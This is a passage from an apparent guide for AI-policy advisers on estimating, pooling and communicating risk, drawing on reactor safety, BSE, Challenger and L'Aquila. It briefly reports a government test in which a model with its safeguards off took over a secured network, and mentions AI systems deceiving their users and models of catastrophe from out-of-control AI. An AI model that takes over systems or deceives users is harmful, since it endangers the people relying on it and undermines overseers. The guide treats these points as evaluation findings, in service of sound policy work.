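
Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the commission. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small. The data were often thin, and the study's team had struggled to account for single causes that disable several parts at once. The team had also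 studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range.

Lewis and colleagues gave the example of three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut a reactor down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion demands. If 1% of single failures also cause the other two rods to fail, all three fail together once in a million. Rasmussen's team multiplied these two bounds and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, a probability 500 times higher.

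Operating experience was too limited to confirm the calculated meltdown rate. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year. The calculated rate was 200 times lower, so most of the reassurance came from the model. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

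A contractor's comparison of the Lewis review with earlier ones for the electricity industry gave a more favorable view of the risk but was no less critical of the error range. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too narrow.

In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent Congress the new policy, which still let staff use the method to compare designs and rank accident sequences. The study's ranking of dangers proved much more useful than its total. It had named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island,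 ten weeks after the announcement, involved a stuck valve and mistakes by operators.

### Structured expert judgement

Some steps in a chain have no data at all, and the adviser has to ask people. An informal meeting is a poor way to do it, because the most senior or most confident person tends to speak first and the others adjust. Structured expert judgement replaces the meeting with a set procedure:

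1. The adviser picks experts who know different parts of the problem and records any stake they have in the answer. For the hospital, that might mean a model tester, a hospital security manager, a police investigator and an insurer.
2. The adviser words each question so that nobody could later dispute the answer. "Will the emergency department turn away ambulances for 24 hours or more before 31 December 2027 because of a cyberattack?" will do. "Will there be a serious incident?" won't.
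3. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it in private, usually as a low, a middle and a high value.
4. The experts see one another's figures, often without names, and discuss them. They are there to swap evidence and find misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree.
5. Each expert revises the estimate, again in private.
6. The adviser combines the revised estimates by a rule chosen beforehand.

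Discussion may do little to change people's views. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took 169 forecasters through four stages over four months in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but reported that few changed their minds. Disagreement that remains after such a process is probably real, and the adviser should report it to policymakers.

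The simplest way to combine the estimates is to weight them equally, but some experts are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to measure this, in which the experts answer extra questions from their own field whose answers the adviser knows and they do not. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and for each one an expert gives a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. About 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only ten do, the expert's ranges are far too narrow, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 times.

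An expert could avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also scores how informative the ranges are. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. This can leave one or two experts deciding the result, which is awkward when eminent colleagues have little or no influence on it.

A contest between forecasting programs illustrates the benefit of selecting the best forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best programs finished only 0.26 points a question behind ten professional human forecasters, whereas a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. The result may not carry over to human experts, and many of the 274 programs may have been careless entries of a kind no adviser would invite onto a panel. Cooke's weighting also depends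 on test questions that resemble the real one. If an expert answers well about last year's ransomware attacks, that is some evidence that they can predict next year's, but very little evidence that they can predict human extinction.

### Pooling the estimates

Suppose three experts put the chance of some harm at 1%, 5% and 30%, and the government will act if the chance exceeds 10%. The simple average is 12%, so the government acts.

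Another common method uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.061, or a probability of about 5.8% (0.061 ÷ 1.061). At that probability the government does nothing, even though the evidence is the same.

| Pooling method | Estimates of 1%, 5% and 30% | Estimates of 0.01%, 5% and 30% |
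|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 12% | 11.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The last column shows the results when the expert with the lowest estimate lowers it further. The average barely changes, because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean of the odds falls by more than three-quarters, so one very confident optimist can greatly reduce the panel's combined estimate.

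The average and the geometric mean suit different situations, though real panels usually involve a mixture of both situations. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, the average is correct. Lewis and colleagues gave the same rule for competing models of a reactor, which is to weight each model's answer by the probability that the model is right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are making rough measurements of one quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

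Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* models catastrophe from out-of-control AI as a chain of steps. It argues that "means are misleading" when the steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6%. That may fairly describe the most likely state of the world, but a threshold probability based on expected loss has to be compared with the mean. For example, if a dam above a town is 90% likely to be sound, with almost no risk of flooding, and 10% likely to be cracked, with a 50% risk, the town is most likely safe but should still plan for a 5% chance of a flood.

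For a decision of that kind, the simple average is therefore the better default, provided the adviser thinks each expert could be right. The adviser should put the chosen rule in writing before the estimates arrive. Otherwise people can pick the rule afterwards to get the result they want, because the simple average gives more support for action than the rule based on odds.

### How forecasts about AI have done

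Many risk estimates depend on how capable AI will be in a year or two, and advisers can check how well forecasters have predicted this in the past. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

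*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that is surveyed every month and produced several of the forecasts. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

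The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

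Forecasters have done better in some areas. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. The same group's forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, the kind of skill that matters most in the hospital example.

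This record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last. It did, so a great many forecasts were wrong in the same direction, and together they are closer to one mistake than to dozens. An adviser has good reason to raise the upper end of a capability forecast, but not to assume that every estimate of harm is too low, since harm also depends on defenders, criminals and luck.

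AI systems now make forecasts too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that one well-known comparison used superforecasters' answers from July 2024, when they had worked largely alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concedes that its baseline dates from 2024. Alexander also writes that AI forecasters still have to prove themselves on some kinds of question, including conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). For risk models, this gap matters more than the choice of baseline, because every step after the first in a risk model's chain of events is a conditional question.

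### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reject such estimates, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

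Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show who is right about small risks, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating them. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but showing this reliably under a standard scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Somebody who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that get surveyed.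 They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom based on a risk estimate has to be able to explain where the estimate came from.

Some replies to Narayanan and Kapoor answer an objection they don't make. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which one can assign a probability to anything. But they say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, only to basing costly policy on these particular estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the better point that stated probabilities hold experts to account, because a vague phrase like "serious concerns" can never be proved wrong.

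Aryeh Englander, commenting under the essay, objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high.

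Events have also weakened one part of their case. They advised anyone who does use the figures to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because forecasting skill usually beats knowledge of the field. But the AI experts predicted AI progress since 2025 more accurately than the superforecasters did. That is little evidence about whether a very capable AI would be dangerous, but it does matter for the earlier steps in the chain, which concern how soon such a system might exist.

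Another comment under the essay describes a problem that better forecasters would not solve. A government weighing a measure needs the probability of harm *if it does nothing*, but most people who give a figure for catastrophe have already allowed, without saying how, for companies and governments reacting to danger. A low figure may then mean that the risk is small or that the forecaster expects somebody to deal with it. If the forecaster meant the latter, a minister who concludes that the risk is small might cancel the measures the forecaster was counting on.

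Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that an official assessment should not present any single extinction figure as if it were a measurement. Their argument is much weaker against estimates like the hospital estimate, where incident records, test results and insurance claims inform at least some of the steps.

### A range, a minority view or no number

When data are scarce, Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single figure, but warned that bounds are useless if they are too wide. A range is too wide if it includes the threshold probability. The hospital's range of 0.3% to 3.3% includes a threshold of 1%, so an adviser using that threshold should say which step causes most of the spread and what it would take to narrow it.

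An adviser also needs to explain what a range of estimates covers. Experts can share a mistake, so the gap between the highest and lowest estimates can be much smaller than the real uncertainty. A cautious adviser recalculates with other models and other ways of combining the estimates, and reports how much the result changes.

A dissenting expert deserves separate mention if the dissent would change the decision and the other experts can't rebut the reasons for it. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove. The group printed his doubt in a footnote, with his initials, directly below its finding that the method was sound. The expert who said 30% in the pooling example deserves the same treatment if that figure rests on an incident the other two have not heard about.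 Reporting only the 12% average would hide that incident from policymakers. If the expert misread the question, the estimate can be corrected without a separate mention.

The pooled figure should not include value judgments. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, scored combinations of policies on harm reduction, cost and what members of the public wanted, and found that changing the weights produced substantially different sets of policies. A minister who sees only the final score can't tell whether an option did badly because it doesn't work or because someone gave cost more weight.

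When the choice of method affects the result more than the evidence does, as with the control rods, it is better to give no number. The adviser can still rank the dangers, compare the measures, and name the finding that would make an estimate possible. The entry in the risk table should read "not estimated" and give the reason, because officials may mistake a blank for zero.

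## Writing and delivering the summary: what readers take from it

A full assessment of an AI system may run to 200 pages, and a minister will probably read only one of them. Whoever writes that page has to leave out nearly everything and can easily omit something the decision depends on.

In December, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and some internal access from the start, took over a small, well-secured network in every run while nobody was defending it. An official might shorten this to "the model took over a well-secured network every time", and a speechwriter might then write "AI can take over secure networks". Neither has lied, but the last version also covers companies with security teams and models with working safeguards, neither of which AISI tested.

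People shortening a summary tend to cut conditions first, because writers put them in side clauses, where they look like padding. AI systems often drop them too when they summarise research. It helps to open the sentence with the most important condition ("Without its safeguards, the model..."), since an editor in a hurry usually cuts from the end.

Readers easily misread "could not rule out" as "can". When OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level, a hurried reader could have concluded that it had, weeks before OpenAI did. The phrase fits a 2% chance, an 80% chance, or a danger that nobody has tested for. An adviser who uses it should explain why the possibility can't be ruled out, because borderline test results call for a different response from missing ones.

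Readers often take "no evidence of" to mean "safe". "We found no evidence that the system complies with dangerous requests" is true whether the system refused three requests or 3,000, so they also need to know how hard the testers looked.

### What two inquiries found

Vets first identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in British cattle in 1986. Three years later, a government working party judged it most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers banned the riskiest parts of the cow from human food and repeatedly told the public that beef was safe to eat. According to the judge-led BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), some of these statements failed to explain that beef was safe only if the meat trade properly followed the precautions. The public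 came to believe that BSE could not pass to humans. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that it probably had passed to humans, and the inquiry concluded that the earlier impression was a significant reason why people felt betrayed. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The Independent reported that the inquiry also urged advisory committees not to "water down" a risk assessment for fear of alarming the public.

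In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Not all engineers gave high estimates of risk, since those at the company that made the main engines put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Feynman also showed how officials turned a warning into a reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber ring that sealed a booster rocket joint, to a depth of one third of the ring's radius. The designers had intended no erosion. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, officials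 described the damage as leaving "a safety factor of three". Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

An adviser can catch both kinds of mistake by sending the finished summary to the testers and asking whether they would sign it. This takes an afternoon, and it works best if the testers see the same page the minister will see, including the headline.

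### Fixed scales for probability words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the warning, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Several organisations have since tied such words to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line, has a scale for its authors. American intelligence analysts follow *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and their British counterparts use a "probability yardstick".

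| IPCC (2007) | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: above 99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |
| Very likely: above 90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: above 66% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Unlikely: below 33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
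| Very unlikely: below 10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |

The scales assign different probabilities to the same words. Intelligence analysts in Washington or London would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The British term "realistic possibility" is probably the easiest to misread, because in ordinary speech it could mean 10%.

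All three scales are too coarse for rare but very serious harms. In the earlier worked example, a 2% chance of harm was well above the threshold for acting, but an analyst following the American directive would write that there is "almost no chance" of it. A minister who read that would very likely make the mistake of doing nothing. For such harms, the adviser needs to give the probability as a number.

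Some practitioners dislike the scales for other reasons. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, called the American one "restrictive and cumbersome" and said analysts were "quite unlikely" to use it. The contributor recalled debates over whether something was likely or very likely when the reader needed to know only that it was likely. This complaint is fair for a quick phone call. It is weaker when a government may spend money or ban something based on a written judgement, because the difference between 60% and 90% can then determine what the government does.

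The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from very low to very high. Its authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Confidence therefore describes the basis for an estimate rather than the likelihood of the event. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got about 5,000 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. They might also say 50% for a bent coin they have never tossed, but with low confidence. The difference matters to a minister because a few tosses could easily change the estimate for the bent coin.

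Readers easily confuse the scales for confidence and likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" sounds like one hesitant statement, though it contains two judgements. The American directive therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

### How readers understand the words

A scale helps only if readers know and use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. For each of 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, the volunteers gave a best estimate of the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest plausible values.

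The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One got no explanation of the words, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The other two saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. One of these saw the IPCC's official range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

| Phrase and official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
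|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 86% | 90% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the typical volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Overall, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range, and putting the range in the sentence reduced this to 41%. Having the table a click away helped only a little, so an adviser shouldn't count on a glossary at the front of a report.

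Readers may understand the two "unlikely" phrases better in practice than these results suggest. Budescu and colleagues had reworded four of those six sentences to balance the experiment, and three of the four contained double negatives, such as "It is very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue". This may have confused some volunteers. But the 41% is harder to dismiss, because these people had the right range in front of them. Their age, sex and general attitudes to climate change did not account for the differences either.

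*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. It compared a format like that of a normal IPCC report, with probability words in the text and a table to explain them, with one that put the numbers beside the words. In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Adding the numbers brought their readings closer to the official meanings and made the words mean more similar things in different languages, which is useful to an international body.

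Budescu also wants the IPCC to change the official ranges, since "very likely" and "very unlikely" are more extreme on its scale than in everyday use. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how Americans in the survey used the words. British and Australian readers agreed with the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. But a wider range for "very unlikely" would give a minister even less information about a rare disaster. Budescu also recommends printing the number beside the word, which avoids having to choose between matching everyday use and keeping the range narrow.

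Readers can also interpret the event itself differently. If an adviser writes that a model is "very unlikely to cause serious harm", one minister may think of a day's disruption at a hospital and another of deaths. Putting a number beside "very unlikely" doesn't fix that, so the adviser has to define the harm as exactly as they would in a question to a panel of experts.

Clear writing can make readers overconfident. In experiments reported in 2016 by the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues, laypeople who read popular science articles tended to become too confident in their own judgement and more willing to override experts than those who read more technical articles. Explicit warnings that the subject was complex and disputed reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A brief on an AI system should still be easy to read, but it ought to tell the minister which parts of the question are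 hard and who still disagrees about them.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often leave out doubts because they fear that people will trust them less. The best-known test of that fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range.

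The pandemic was a harder test because people were frightened and the figures kept changing. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in several countries about COVID-19 statistics. Adding a numerical range made people trust the figure slightly less but did not affect their trust in its source.

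So readers understand numerical ranges better than words alone, and the ranges reduce their trust in the source little or not at all. But this evidence comes from members of the public who read a short text once and had nothing to decide. A minister who has to defend a ban in parliament may react worse to "between 0.3% and 3.3%", and might turn to an adviser who sounds more certain.

The experiments also didn't test how people react when a confident statement turns out to be wrong, which is when the public's trust in British ministers collapsed over BSE. Van der Bles warned in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may react badly if they feel misled by estimates presented as certain.

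### A worked example

Tern is an invented AI system that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, and all the figures in this example are invented too. A university team ran it on recordings and reported the following result:

"We evaluated Tern v3.1 retrospectively on 40,000 recorded calls from adults in two cities. A clinical panel classified 1,200 calls as life-threatening. Tern failed to give top priority to 6 of these (0.5%), and call handlers failed to do so for 18 (1.5%). Of the remaining 38,800 calls, Tern gave top priority to 3,880 (10%) and handlers to 3,104 (8%). Tern gave top priority to all 60 life-threatening calls that were interpreter-assisted."

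Someone in the ministry's press office turns this into one line: "Tests show that Tern is three times safer than human call handlers."

The "three times" is correct, since 18 is three times 6, but the team didn't measure overall safety. Tern missed fewer emergencies but raised more false alarms, and each false alarm sends an ambulance to someone who could have waited. The line also omits that the team used recordings and left out children and the countryside. The word "is" presents one version's results as a permanent quality of the product. A hostile writer could have drawn an equally misleading line from the same paragraph, such as "AI fails to spot life-threatening calls".

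A useful brief would take about half a page:

> We need your decision by 30 June on whether ambulance services may use Tern to rank emergency calls from September. On recorded calls, Tern missed 6 of 1,200 life-threatening cases and call handlers missed 18. Tern also raised more false alarms, which in use would mean about 19 extra emergency dispatches for every 1,000 calls. The team tested one version, on calls from adults in two cities. Nobody has tested Tern on live calls, in rural areas or on calls about children. Tern missed none of the 60 life-threatening calls that went through an interpreter, but with so few calls its true miss rate could be as high as 5%. In these two cities, Tern is likely (70–80%) to reduce missed emergencies. Our confidence is medium. The test was large and the doctors' panel was independent, but staff may behave differently once a system is advising them, and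 we can't yet estimate whether the extra dispatches would delay ambulances enough to cancel the benefit. A four-week trial in which Tern ranks live calls but staff ignore its rankings could change our view. We would advise against Tern if it missed more emergencies than staff did, or if the extra dispatches would have added over a minute to the average wait. You could: (1) refuse, in which case staff would go on missing about 15 in every 1,000 life-threatening calls; (2) hold the trial first and decide in November; (3) allow Tern in the two cities, where staff may use it to raise a call's priority but never to lower it, which should catch more emergencies but cause more false alarms; or (4) allow it everywhere, though we have no evidence for rural areas or children. Tern's supplier paid for the test but did not choose the calls.

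The brief gives counts and a percentage range, so the minister can see that the comparison depends on 24 missed calls. It doesn't explain how Tern works, because none of the options depends on that, and an annex can explain it for anyone who asks. The part about what would change the advisers' view follows the American intelligence directive, which tells analysts to explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, to name signs that would make them more or less so.

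The 70–80% likelihood is a judgement by the people who wrote the brief, and another careful team might have written 60–85%. Tern is fairly unlikely to have done better on the recordings by luck alone. Most of the doubt comes from the move to live calls, so the brief doesn't recommend an option but shows what a trial would settle.

Somebody will want a single sentence for a speech, so the advisers should write it themselves: "On recorded calls from adults in two cities, Tern missed fewer emergencies than staff but raised more false alarms." This is longer than the press office's line, but it is short enough for a minister to say aloud and won't have to be withdrawn. Before sending the brief, the advisers can also give a colleague who hasn't followed the case two minutes to read it, then take it away and ask what Tern does well and where nobody has tested it. If the colleague answers that Tern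 is safer than people, the brief needs more work.

### Briefing in person

Ministers and legislators often hear about AI in meetings rather than read about it, and they remember less of the wording afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 about why meetings on catastrophic AI risk go badly. He imagined a senior policymaker who starts the day thinking about a war in Europe, rising prices, tension between the United States and China, and several groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a doctorate announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone.

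Clark thinks that people with this view often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound" and don't put themselves in the policymaker's place. He adds that a policymaker who acts gets little reward. If the policy works, most people will never know there was a danger, and the policymaker can't easily find out whether the policy averted it. The experts who asked for the policy are likely to say it was only the minimum.

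Clark's account is an imagined scene, and his company has its own interests in AI policy, but the account still suggests some practical changes. An adviser can start with the decision the policymaker faces that week and discuss risks to civilisation only when they become relevant. The two can also agree beforehand on what would count as success, such as a tested plan for running hospitals without their computers, so that the policy has a visible result even if the catastrophe never comes.

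A staff member at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, described in 2026 what she had learned from more than 140 of the group's briefings, mostly of British parliamentarians. Many had teams of only two to five people to handle everything from local bus services to national legislation. They were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. Their party mattered less than she had expected, and their personal background, such as earlier work on a related law, mattered more.

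One parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises possible next steps much earlier. She also advises people never to change their message to suit a party, and thinks that speaking carefully and knowledgeably earns more trust than sounding sure. When she first showed people the group's statement, which mentions the risk of extinction, they told her that no politician would sign it, but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. She concludes that a handful of early reactions are too few to justify abandoning a central message.

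This is useful evidence about what legislators ask and how little time they have, but much weaker evidence about what they understood. ControlAI measures its success by public support for its position, and the people who agreed to a meeting may have been more open to persuasion than those who didn't. Nobody checked later whether the legislators could explain the argument or the best objections to it. When a legislator asks "what can I do?", a campaigner will offer the step the campaign wants, but an adviser acting as an honest broker should offer several options, including waiting. The adviser has done the job well even if the minister picks the option the adviser likes least.

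In a method called teach-back, doctors ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words. An adviser can do the same without seeming rude by asking the minister, "What will you tell the cabinet about this?" If the minister replies that the system can't fail, the adviser still has time to correct the misunderstanding. It also helps to leave the half-page brief with the minister and to send a short note the same day recording what the adviser said, because people in the meeting may remember it differently.

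### When advisers end up reassuring the public

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A laboratory technician alarmed residents by predicting large earthquakes from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists don't consider reliable. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, arranged for leading earthquake experts to meet in the city on 31 March. In a phone call that police recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation meant to calm people.

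The experts met for about an hour and agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes. They also agreed that a large one was unlikely, though they could not rule it out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had already told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

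He was wrong to be certain, and he was also wrong about the physics. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 one, so a few months of small tremors can't release the energy of a large earthquake. At half past three in the morning on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck and killed 309 people. Some bereaved relatives later testified that their families used to go outdoors after a tremor, but had stayed in that night because of the reassurances.

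In 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had based their case on the careless assessment of the risk and the reassurance that went with it, though many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

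The courts decided that the experts were not criminally responsible for what an official had said. But the meeting still failed to give the people of L'Aquila the advice they needed. They had to decide whether to sleep indoors. A night in the car is a minor hardship compared with being in a house that collapses, so for some families even a chance well below 1% might have been enough to justify sleeping outside. The experts mostly discussed whether anyone could predict an earthquake. Nobody told residents that the risk was low but higher than usual, and that people in weak old buildings had an easy way to protect themselves.

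An adviser on AI could get a similar invitation after a cyberattack on a hospital, when officials want an expert beside them to say that the other hospitals are safe. The adviser should ask what the event is for and who will speak first. If it is meant to calm people, the adviser can agree to attend on condition of publishing a short statement in their own words the same day. In it, the adviser might explain that investigators have checked 12 of 200 hospitals and found no sign of the attackers, that they have yet to check the rest, and that patients with urgent appointments should phone before they travel.

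## How a decision-maker can judge an adviser

A minister may receive two clear briefs that contradict each other. Suppose Ruth, who tests AI models for the company that makes them, tells a health minister that a new model's safeguards will stop criminals from using it against hospitals. Omar, who studies AI security at a university, tells the minister that they won't. The minister can't repeat their tests and wouldn't know how to interpret the results.

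Hardwig thought that a layman who can't rank two experts has no rational way to choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out which witness was there and has good eyesight, and Goldman looked for similar evidence about experts. He listed five sources:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
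- the number of other experts who agree with each of them
- other experts' opinions of their competence, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments, numbers and reputations

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it. Most of what Ruth and Omar say about safeguards is esoteric, so the minister can't judge their arguments directly. But if Ruth answers each of Omar's objections and he answers none of hers, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give one without knowing much.

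Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that the test is too easy to cheat, because a good coach can train someone to respond confidently to every objection without having a real answer. AI companies can afford good coaches, and anyone can now get a fluent rebuttal from an AI model in seconds. The minister will probably learn more by looking for a point that is central to the dispute and that a non-expert can check. For example, if Ruth says that Omar tested an old version of the model, an official can look up the version number.

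Counting the experts on each side can badly mislead a minister, even though it seems safer. Suppose the minister starts with odds of 1:4 (a probability of 20%) that criminals can get past the safeguards, and that an expert like Omar affirms such a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Omar is then four times as likely to affirm the claim if it is true, so his affirmation multiplies the odds by four, to 1:1.

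Omar's colleague Zoe now agrees with him. If she ran her own tests and is as reliable as he is, the odds rise to 4:1, or 80%. If she only repeats what Omar says, she would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, and the odds stay at 1:1.

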